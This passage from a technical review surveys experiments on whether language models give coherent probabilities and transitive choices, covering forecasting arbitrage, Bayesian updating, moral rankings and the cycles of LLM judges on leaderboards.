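Z₁ can average zero even when individual sets of answers are incoherent, because positive and negative errors can cancel across the 24 pairs. Paleka and colleagues instead scored each set separately. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the questions had known answers and concerned events after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as the negation of a question or a combination of two. The tested models, all from 2024, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models, and they saw each question separately.

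The table lists the ten checks and how often o1-mini, one of the reasoning models, failed each. P(B given A) is the probability of B if A happens. A set fails if it allows a guaranteed profit of at least .01 in the logarithmic market described earlier.

| Check | Condition | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
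| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 48% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% | 54% |
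| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

The "and-or" check requires Z₁ to equal zero. Z₁ averaged close to zero for the models that Zhu and Griffiths tested, but on the questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini failed this check more often than any other check. The "consequence" and "and" checks have low failure rates partly because they allow a range of answers. The "or" check also allows a range, but o1-mini failed it almost half the time.

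Some failures may come from flawed questions rather than from the forecaster. A second model call removed related questions that didn't have the intended logical structure, but any that remained would make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. Such errors are hard to avoid with questions about politics or business, where the exact negation of a question depends on the detailed rules for resolving it.

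### Dutch books on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar avoided that problem by using events whose logical relations are exact. They chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks on each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. Each prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, but did not name the stock. The next day's return could fall below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. These four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the combination with no ranges and the one with all four. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session and then used the linear program described earlier to find the arbitrage profit.

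GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest average profit of the 15 models, .0021 per unit staked. Because the profit is also a distance, moving each answer by about a fifth of a percentage point would have been enough to make a typical set coherent. The profit was at least .001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least .01 on six, far more than rounding to four decimal places can explain. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, .199, so at least one of its answers typically had to move by about 20 percentage points.

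Accuracy varied much less than arbitrage profit. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, and a constant answer of .5 scores .25. The 15 models scored between .197 and .216. Even a perfect forecaster would score well above zero if returns are mostly unpredictable. Squaring also shrinks small errors, since an answer that is off by .02 raises the expected score for that event by .0004, and one that is off by .2 raises it by .04. Arbitrage profit isn't squared and can be zero even when returns are unpredictable, so it distinguishes the models better. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score.

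The ranking has some limitations. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for most of their work because it had looked coherent in early trials on other data. Some newer models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could inflate their measured accuracy. This wouldn't invalidate the coherence test, though, because a model that had memorised the outcomes would give coherent probabilities.

#### Events that combine stocks or days

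Next, Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the histories of two stocks and added 16 questions about both, such as the chance that both returns would be above 1. This raised the average profit by .0024 compared with asking about each stock separately. Questions that combined several days also raised it.

Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, so the increase might come only from the larger number of questions. To check, the researchers compared sets of eight questions. In a linked set, four of the answers have to add up to one of the others. For example, the probability that stock A rises sharply must equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while stock B falls into each of its four ranges. A dispersed set also has four questions about one stock and four about both, but none of its answers has to equal the sum of four others. The profit was higher for the linked sets,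 by .0010 for two stocks and .0021 for two days, so the logical connections between questions matter as well as the number of questions.

#### Changes to the prompt

The same 14 events gave very different results when the researchers changed the prompt. All of these tests used GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them and adjust by judgment | Much higher |
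| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Close to zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant note from the user | Higher for most notes |

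Giving the model the counts helped, but results got worse when it was told to make the same counts itself, possibly because the instructions leave room for a different adjustment in every session, whereas a printed count is the same each time. The headline could have a similar effect to the instructions. It may well be useful, but the model has to work out what it implies for 14 events in 14 separate sessions.

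Averaging the five runs helped little because the model gave the same answer in all of them 95% of the time. Most of the incoherence therefore didn't come from random sampling.

Irrelevant notes had some of the largest effects, raising the profit by up to a factor of ten. The two worst notes reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and said that the user felt optimistic. Even notes about having had coffee or about a phone battery at 70% raised the profit significantly. A note that pulls every answer towards .7 raises the answers for both an event and its complement, so they sum to more than 1.

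The near-zero profit for 14 events in one prompt suggests that the model can make its answers consistent with each other when it sees all of them. But people normally ask one question at a time. The result also comes from one model and one kind of question. Andrews and Sarkar caution that the ranking of the 15 models might change under a different prompt.

### Adding up over a hidden cause

The stock experiment gave the model every fact it needed. Many forecasts also depend on something hidden, such as whether a source is reliable. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on such cases. It is a small, single-author preprint, but its design separates two problems that are easy to confuse.

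One item asks whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives the track records of three sources and what each now reports, and states how often careful and careless sources are right. The probability that the plant closes can be worked out directly or by way of a hidden fact, such as whether one of the sources, the Gazette, is careful:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | .307 |
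| Is the Gazette careful? | .258 |
| Will the plant close, given that the Gazette is careful? | .114 |
| Will the plant close, given that the Gazette is careless? | .374 |

By the law of total probability, the first answer must equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities of careful and careless: .258 × .114 + .742 × .374 = .307. Potash asked for all the parts in separate chats and compared the model's direct answer with the total from its parts. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the direct answer were .40 but the parts gave .307, the residual would be −.41 − (−.81), or about .41. Near a probability of .5, a residual of .1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

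The test matters for proposals to build AI systems that only predict. LawZero, a research organisation, plans a predictor called Scientist AI that can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and both methods should give the same answer. Potash wanted to know whether the two methods already give matching answers in ordinary models.

#### Noise from rewording

A residual can come from unstable answers or from judgments that really conflict. Potash therefore asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the residuals are .3, 0 and −.3, they average out and the problem is instability. If they are .3, .25 and .35, the conflict remains however the question is worded. Averaging over three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance, so the size of the persistent part is estimated from

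persistent² = the average over questions of (mean residual)² − noise² / 3

The results, with 95% intervals for the persistent part, are:

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | .08 | .08 (.02 to .13) | .16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .12 | .00 (.00 to .14) | .34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | .15 | .27 (.10 to .40) | .30 | 16,900 |
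| Grok 4.7 | .21 | .21 (.00 to .32) | .51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .26 | .28 (.10 to .40) | .50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | .26 | .11 (.00 to .25) | .53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | .37 | .35 (.15 to .48) | .64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with mean residuals of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. GLM and Gemini had the same mean residual, but more of Gemini's persisted across wordings, so averaging over wordings should help GLM more. DeepSeek was exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. The persistent part of its residual can exceed the mean residual because squaring gives those few items more weight.

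The persistent errors mostly differed from item to item. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the totals of its answers for the parts, and Gemini's tended to be lower. These tendencies explain little of the incoherence, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't fix it.

Rewording caused a lot of noise here, whereas repeating a question hardly changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers in the stock experiment. These results are compatible, because repeating an identical prompt can't reveal sensitivity to wording. A researcher who only repeats the prompt might mistake an effect of the wording for a stable judgment.

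The main weakness is the small sample. The estimates of noise and persistence rest on 83 comparisons from 57 items, so most of the intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 appears to have no persistent incoherence, but its interval goes up to .14, which is above the estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, and the conditional questions used only one framing.

### Why simple checks can pass when richer ones fail

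The models Potash tested almost always passed the simplest checks. Their probabilities for the possible hidden causes summed to within .02 of 1 in the median case. They did nearly as well on problems that only required calculating from stated numbers, with mean residuals of at most .055. The largest residuals, averaging .64 for Gemini and .80 for Haiku, came from claims with several linked parts and evidence described in words such as "usually".

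When the prompt described three possible machine faults in words, six of the seven models had mean residuals of .11 or less, so the use of words alone did not make the harder claims difficult. Those claims also required the model to combine uncertain facts about several sources and several parts of a claim. A model can give coherent answers to "Will it happen?" and "Will it not happen?" by working out one probability and subtracting it from 1, but for a hidden cause it has to reach compatible probabilities through different calculations in different chats.

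Simple checks can also miss large errors because some errors cancel. The forecaster in the earlier example pulls every answer towards .5 and still passes the negation check, because it gives .18 to an event and .82 to its complement. But its probabilities for four ranges of stock returns, one of which must occur, would sum to 1.2. Paleka and colleagues point out an even simpler case, a forecaster that answers .5 to every question. It passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because its answers for "A" and "B given A" multiply to .25, while its answer for "A and B" is .5.

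Even so, o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the sets in the 2024 experiment. Those questions were about real events, and the prompts gave no table or records to calculate from, so the model had to form a new estimate each time. The tested models are also two years apart. Nobody has run the same simple checks on the same questions with both generations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from more self-contained questions.

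### Coherence and accuracy

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. In the stock experiment, the ranking of the 15 models by arbitrage profit closely matched their ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of .91. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of .62 between total arbitrage and Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and .49 on news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had slightly lower correlations with Brier score, at .55 and .38.

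How closely consistency tracks forecasting accuracy depends heavily on the check. The conditional check had correlations of .92 and .71 with the Brier score on the two sets of questions. The negation check had correlations of .60 on one set and −.36 on the news questions, where the models that were better at negation were, if anything, slightly worse forecasters. This fits the fact that a model can pass the negation check by always answering .5, which takes no knowledge of the world. The conditional check is harder to pass by accident. However, the correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out those with Brier scores worse than .25.

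These correlations compare different models, so they may just show that generally better models do better at both tasks. Potash controlled for this by comparing answers from the same model. In all seven models, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations from .40 to .62). For Gemini, the average error in log-odds was .41 when the residual was at most .1 and 1.68 when it was above .5.

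Part of the link between residuals and errors is unavoidable. If the direct answer is .7 and the parts give .5, at least one of these two estimates must be off by .1 or more. Harder questions could also increase both. The residual is still useful as a warning because it can be computed before anyone knows the outcome.

A gap between the direct answer and the total from the parts can warn of an error, but it doesn't show which answer is less accurate. When the two differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, the total was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. Across all items, the total was closer than the direct answer less than half the time for every model. Breaking a question into parts is therefore better for detecting errors than for correcting them, which agrees with the earlier finding that ArbitrageForecaster made forecasts more consistent without making them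 more accurate.

### Updating on evidence

A model should also change its probabilities by the right amount when it learns something. Bayes' theorem gives the rule. If A and B are two possibilities, then

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence given A) / P(evidence given B)

Suppose someone's favourite author is equally likely to be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and an Austen fan is four times as likely as a Shakespeare fan to say "I prefer reading social observers". After the person says this, the odds should be 4 to 1 for Austen, or a probability of .8.

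In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used examples like this to define the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. The expected update is the logarithm of the ratio on the right, and the observed update is the actual change in the log-odds. The coefficient is the correlation between the two. They calculated it over 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and previous conversation. It ranged from .48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to .74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Across the models tested, it correlated at .91 with the logarithm of model size.

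A model can have a high coefficient and still make updates of the wrong size. One that always moved half as far as it should, in log-odds, would have a coefficient of 1. Every model moved too little on average. For the models whose slopes Imran and colleagues list, the observed update grew by only .30 to .48 for each unit of expected update. With a slope of .5, the odds for Austen would rise only to 2 to 1, or a probability of .67.

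The experiment used string probabilities from models without chat training, so the results don't apply directly to stated numbers. Imran and colleagues suspect that the low slopes are related to how improbable the remarks were compared with the names. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) adapts the coefficient to stated probabilities in games, where the evidence is an opponent's move. The opponent is also a language model, so the expected update can be calculated from its own probability for each move.

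#### Drift in repeated answers

A coherent forecaster also can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction on average. In the earlier example, clear and cloudy mornings are equally common, and the chance of rain is .2 after a clear morning and .8 after a cloudy one, so the forecast the evening before should be .5. A forecaster who said .6 could expect to lower it, on average, by morning. A sequence of forecasts whose expected next value always equals the current one is a martingale. The condition is the law of total probability again, with future evidence in place of a hidden cause.

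In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one reply. They recorded the token probabilities of the options after each answer. The model received no new outside information, so its average probabilities shouldn't have drifted, but they did for about the first five answers before settling. Putting a few independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning.

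A model's probabilities can settle and still be inaccurate or poorly calibrated. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a set of common-sense questions in this way, its accuracy was 50%, against 78% when it answered each question once. Adding five sampled answers to the prompt brought accuracy back to 78%, but the calibration error was .197, compared with .107 for a single answer. On a different test, the same change reduced the calibration error from .246 to .128. Kim and colleagues conclude that a lack of drift is necessary for coherent updating but doesn't make a model calibrated. They also note that a stable average is only part of what a martingale requires. The main tests covered two small models, so the five-answer figure may not apply to larger ones.

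### Whether more reasoning helps

Potash found no sign that models that reason longer are more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they also differed from the others in developer and training. Comparing the three wordings of one question is fairer because the model and the problem stay the same. Answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −.08 and .13 and intervals that included zero for every model.

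In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that reasoning can make models' beliefs less coherent. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit debating forum and decisions on academic papers. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it supported the claim at each step. The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in this rating from its starting value. It should be zero for a coherent reasoner, whose starting belief doesn't predict which way the belief will move.

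The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average slope was .037 per step on forecasting questions and .103 on the debating forum. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average, which was .072 with that instruction and .075 without it. On forecasting questions, setups with larger slopes had worse Brier scores.

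A positive slope could also arise without any error in reasoning, if first guesses are too cautious and good reasoning moves them away from .5. The worse Brier scores are evidence against this explanation, but they come from comparing setups that also differ in other ways. The scores also reflect how the judge read the text, so they may not match the probabilities that the models would have stated. Two human raters, who each scored about 20 problems, agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of .88 and .72).

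More reasoning didn't reliably improve coherence in either experiment. Potash compared final answers to related questions, while He and colleagues followed one belief through a chain of reasoning. Neither experiment set how much a given model reasoned and measured the effect on coherence, so much more reasoning could still help.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when all 14 stock events were in one prompt, and less coherent when the prompt prescribed a procedure for each event separately. A model may reason at length about one question without considering the related questions whose answers must be consistent with it.

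## Repeated-choice experiments on transitivity

To test a model for transitivity, researchers list some options, ask the model to choose between every pair, and check whether the choices fit a ranking. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so most experiments either ask about each pair many times or read the choice probabilities from the model's token probabilities. Counting the cycles in the answers is a poor way to compare how transitive models are.

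### Why counting cycles misleads

Some cycles occur by chance. Coin tosses, as noted earlier, put three options in a cycle a quarter of the time, and with longer lists they hardly ever form a ranking:

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns of choices | Patterns that are rankings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

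The expected number of cycles also depends on the number of options. Seven options contain 35 groups of three, so choosing at random within each pair would produce an average of 8.75 three-option cycles. Two cycles are far fewer than chance would produce with seven options, but the maximum possible with four.

A model with a firm ranking also produces cycles if it sometimes slips. Suppose it ranks the train first, the flight second and the bus third, but gives the wrong answer to each question with probability e. Its answers form a cycle if only the comparison of train and bus goes wrong, or if only that comparison goes right:

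P(cycle) = (1 − e)² × e + e² × (1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If a model has transitive preferences but gets one in ten pairwise choices wrong, independently and at random, 9% of triples will be cycles. If it gets one in five wrong, 16% will be. A 9% cycle rate is therefore no evidence that the model has cyclic preferences.

The number of cycles also doesn't measure how far the choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks 102 shapes by the numbers on them, from 101 down to 0, and whose choices follow that ranking with one exception. Reversing that one choice would make the choices transitive, whichever choice it is, but the number of cycles varies. If 0 beats 2, there is one cycle (2 beats 1, 1 beats 0, 0 beats 2), while if 0 beats 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each number in between.

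The same researchers gave 18 students three sets of five gambles and asked about each pair 20 times, which allowed up to 100 three-gamble cycles per student in each set. Only two of the 54 results clearly violated transitivity under a proper statistical test. Both came from one student, with 29 cycles in one set and 46 in the other. Twelve of the results that passed had more than 29 cycles, and one had 55. Someone who is nearly indifferent between the gambles will produce about as many cycles as coin flips would, without any stable cyclic preference.

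### Testing regions of choice probabilities

A better method is to estimate the choice probabilities and check whether they lie in a region that transitivity allows. Three options form three pairs, each with its own choice probability, so a model's behaviour is a point in a cube. The axes are the probabilities of choosing the train over the flight, the flight over the bus, and the bus over the train. At the corners (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), the model's choices always form a cycle, in one direction or the other.

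Weak stochastic transitivity, which requires the majority choices to fit a ranking, excludes the eighth of the cube around each of these corners and leaves three quarters of the volume. The mixture model, in which every choice follows a ranking drawn at random, excludes the points where the three probabilities sum to more than 2 or less than 1. This cuts off both corners diagonally and leaves two thirds of the volume. With five options, Song and colleagues put the share of combinations allowed at 12% for weak stochastic transitivity and 5% for the mixture model.

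A Bayes factor compares each region with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. If every combination is equally likely beforehand, it has a simple form:

Bayes factor = P(region, given the data) / P(region, before the data)

For example, suppose a model chooses between each pair of options in 20 runs, and picks the train over the flight in 14, the flight over the bus in 14, and the bus over the train in 14. The probability that the true choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity falls from .75 to about .11, so the Bayes factor is .11/.75, or .15. For the mixture model, the probability falls from .67 to about .38, so the Bayes factor is .57. Song and colleagues treat Bayes factors below .316 as substantial evidence against transitivity and those above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it. By this standard, the data count against weak stochastic transitivity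 and are inconclusive about the mixture model.

The size of the region limits how strong the evidence for transitivity can be. If the region fills 75% of the cube, the Bayes factor is at most 1/.75, or 1.33, even when the data put all the probability inside it. No number of repetitions can therefore give substantial support for transitivity with three options. With five options, the maximum Bayes factor is about 8.5 for weak stochastic transitivity and 20 for the mixture model.

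The method assumes that repeated choices are independent draws from fixed probabilities. Regenwetter and colleagues put unrelated gambles between the repetitions to keep the students from answering from memory. A language model that gets each question in a new chat can't see its earlier answers, so the assumption is safer for models than for people, as long as the prompt stays the same.

### Ten versions of Llama

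Song and colleagues applied this test to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Five were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other five were further trained to chat or follow instructions. All are now several generations old.

The researchers took five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. In one set, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the prize falling by 25 cents each time the chance rose by 1/24. They wrote each question in six formats, giving chances as fractions or percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, the word "dollars", or neither. They gave each model every pair in both orders with ten random seeds, which produced 20 choices per pair and format and 60,000 choices overall. The prompt ended with "I choose Gamble", and the model could add only one token.

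Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten were against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from the format with percentages and dollar signs, although the format doesn't change what a gamble is worth. Song and colleagues suspect that the further training these versions received made their answers more variable, but they can't confirm this from their experiment.

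The base models' lack of transitivity violations is weak evidence that they have transitive preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders before testing, so a model that always picked the first gamble would have chosen each gamble in exactly 10 of its 20 trials. Those choice probabilities lie at the centre of the mixture region and would give a Bayes factor close to the maximum of 20. A model with no preferences can therefore pass this test. The mixture model was the best description in most cases, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because its smaller region also gives it the higher Bayes factor whenever both models fit the data well.

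### Rankings of moral violations

Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling error by calculating the choice probabilities from the models' token probabilities. They tested Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast between January and April 2026, all with reasoning turned off. Each question described two wrongs in one sentence each, such as swerving to run over a squirrel and cheating strangers at cards, and asked which was morally worse. Across the questions, the wrongs violated seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

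Each model produced 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities, one set for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The researchers could check each set against three definitions of transitive choice without using Bayes factors. A set fits a single ranking if its majority choices are transitive, and fits it decisively if the model also follows that ranking with probability at least .9 on every pair. A set fits a mixture if some distribution over the 5,040 possible rankings yields all 21 probabilities. The researchers checked this last condition with a linear program because, with seven options, satisfying the triangle inequality doesn't guarantee that such a distribution exists.

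| Sets that passed, out of 12 | Single ranking | Single ranking at .9 | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Choosing by coin toss would produce a ranking of seven options about once in 400 attempts, so 36 passes out of 60 can't be luck. But most models' choices followed their rankings only loosely. DeepSeek's choices formed a majority ranking in nine sets and didn't follow it at the .9 level in any of them.

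The low pass rate for mixtures is harder to interpret. Using exact probabilities removes sampling error, but it also means that even a small discrepancy can count as a failure. If a model picks x over y and y over z with probability .999 each, and x over z with probability .95, the sum around the cycle is 2.048. This is just above the limit of 2, so the model fails even though it almost always follows its ranking. Something like this must have happened to GPT-5.2, which passed the .9 test on six sets but the mixture test on only five. Wasson and colleagues report which sets failed, and a measure of distance, such as the arbitrage profit, would also show by how much.

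#### Position and averaging

Reversing the presentation order changed the results in most cases, as described earlier. Of 30 comparisons, it changed whether a model had a majority ranking in 8 and whether the model's choices fit a mixture in 5.

Position bias can also create a ranking where a model has none. If the prompts always list the principles in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first situation will appear to rank them in that sequence, and reversing the order will reverse the ranking. Some results look like this. At the fifth level of severity, Llama 4 ranked sanctity worst and loyalty least bad in one order, but the two switched places in the other order and the remaining five principles were nearly reversed as well, yet both sets count as passes.

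Averaging over all 12 sets hid these problems. The four models with a clear average ranking also passed the mixture test, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last, much like most people in an earlier experiment. Gemini passed the mixture test on average although it had failed on every individual set. The mixture region is convex, so the average must pass if every set passes, but it can also pass when every set fails, because points outside the region can average to a point inside it. With single rankings, averaging can create a fit or destroy one. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, x beats y, y beats z and x beats z with probabilities .9, .6 and .9 in one set and .2, .9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages of .55, .75 and .45 form a cycle.

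#### What the results mean for moral competence

Wasson and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the morally relevant considerations). A military assistant might judge target A worse to hit than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and justify each judgement persuasively. It would perform well on every question, but no scale of wrongness could produce all three answers. The researchers conclude that a model whose choices fit no ranking shouldn't be credited with weighing moral values. They don't credit a model with this just because its choices do fit a ranking, since a process with no moral content could also produce one. They think only one of the five models, GPT-5.2, came close to the structure that competence would require.

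They also do not settle which definition a model should satisfy. A model that serves people with different values might reasonably draw on several rankings, while one that applies a hospital's protocol should follow a single ranking decisively.

Failing all three tests is weaker evidence against competence than this argument implies. The mixture model allows a decision-maker's priorities to vary, but not with the pair being compared. Someone might give more weight to cruelty when one of the two wrongs involves an animal, because the comparison brings cruelty to mind. That person is weighing moral considerations, though inconsistently, and could fail all three tests.

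The experiment also has two acknowledged limits. The models couldn't reason before answering, and the human ratings used to set the severity levels don't match exactly across types of violation. People rated violations of physical care as worse than those of loyalty at every level, so a model that ranks physical care above loyalty may be responding to severity. The mismatch affects how to interpret a model's ranking, but not whether the model has one.

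### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to judge other models' answers, because human judges are slow and expensive. The judge typically sees two answers and picks the better one, so a ranking of many answers depends on its choices being transitive.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tested ten models as judges on three tasks: comparing the coherence of summaries, comparing the relevance of documents to a query, and putting events in order. They measured three properties:

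- Transitivity is the share of randomly chosen groups of five items without any cycle. Coin tosses would score 11.7%.
- Commutativity is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same item after the two swap places. Coin tosses would score 50%.
- Negation invariance is the share of questions for which the judge reverses its answer when the question is reversed, for example from "which is better" to "which is worse". Coin tosses would again score 50%.

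Here are the results on summaries for six of the judges. The second column shows transitivity when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, and the other columns show results for direct answers.

| Judge | Transitivity | Transitivity with reasoning | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.3% | 42.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 64.7% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
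| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 63.3% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Phi-3 medium | 96.2% | 82.3% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek v2 | 93.1% | 79.4% | 72.8% | 84.9% |

Mistral's scores show why transitivity alone is a poor test of a judge. Its preferences contained almost no cycles, yet its choice changed on 40% of pairs when the summaries swapped places, and its answers to reversed questions were no better than chance. A judge that strongly favours one position could produce such scores. Commutativity, or making the same choice when the order is swapped, was also a better guide than transitivity to agreement with human judges. When Liu and colleagues reworded the prompt in ten ways, the wordings that produced higher commutativity generally also produced judgments closer to those of humans.

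#### Reasoning and transitivity

Writing out reasoning lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. The size of the drop varied a lot, even for the same model. DeepSeek's transitivity fell by 14 points on summaries but by less than one on documents. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to apply different standards in different comparisons, like the traveller who thinks about price in one choice and comfort in the next. They also found that judges with more cycles gave inconsistent answers more often when asked the same question ten times, so some of the drop may just be inconsistency between samples.

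Judgements can become less transitive without getting worse. DeepSeek agreed with people about summaries slightly more often with reasoning (74.9%) than without it (72.7%). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports higher accuracy and more intransitivity when judges reason before comparing two texts.

Andrews cites contrary evidence from a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, who tested models on transitivity and the other axioms of expected utility. They found widespread violations, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. The judges in *Aligning with Logic* were older models that reasoned only because they were prompted to, so the conflict may come from the models, the tasks or both.

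### Effects on leaderboards

Cycles matter when a leaderboard compares every model with one fixed opponent. AlpacaEval, a popular instruction-following benchmark, ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of GPT-4-Turbo. If the judge's preferences are not transitive, a different opponent may produce a different ranking.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested transitivity with 20 models and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each comparison was run in both orders, and the judge's token probabilities were averaged. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three competing models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% throughout, not far below the 25% expected from random choices.

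Under the formula for a noisy ranking, error rates of about 4% and 9% would be enough to explain the results for GPT-4-Turbo. The order of the answers accounts for some of the cycles, since they were more common where swapping the answers changed the verdict. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of instructions had at least one such change. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where its verdicts did not depend on the order. Xu and colleagues think it may apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are about equally good.

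Over a whole benchmark, the cycles on individual instructions largely cancelled out. No three models formed a cycle in their average win rates, but the sizes of those rates were still inconsistent with Luce's rule. GPT-4-Turbo, as a competitor, tied with GPT-4o at .50, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus at .68. Under Luce's rule, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus at .68, but its rate was .72. These rates still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

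Even so, small discrepancies can reorder a leaderboard. GPT-4-Turbo ranks above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the opponent, but the two tie when GPT-4o is the opponent. Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings, each using a different one of the 20 models as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and on average two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position.

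#### Remedies

Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. They then fit the Bradley-Terry model, another name for Luce's rule, to find the scores that best explain all the results. The rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website was .964, compared with .950 for AlpacaEval. The tournament stops the ranking from depending on one opponent, although it doesn't remove the judge's cycles. To save computing, a new model can be matched only with opponents near its estimated level, which takes about five matches instead of 20 on a leaderboard of 20 models.

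Changing the prompt helped less. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles, while letting the judge declare ties increased it. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning reduced position bias but also increased the number of cycles. Averaging over both orders instead of assigning positions at random reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averages tended to be near .5. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from better prompts as limited and instead cleans the data used to train judges.

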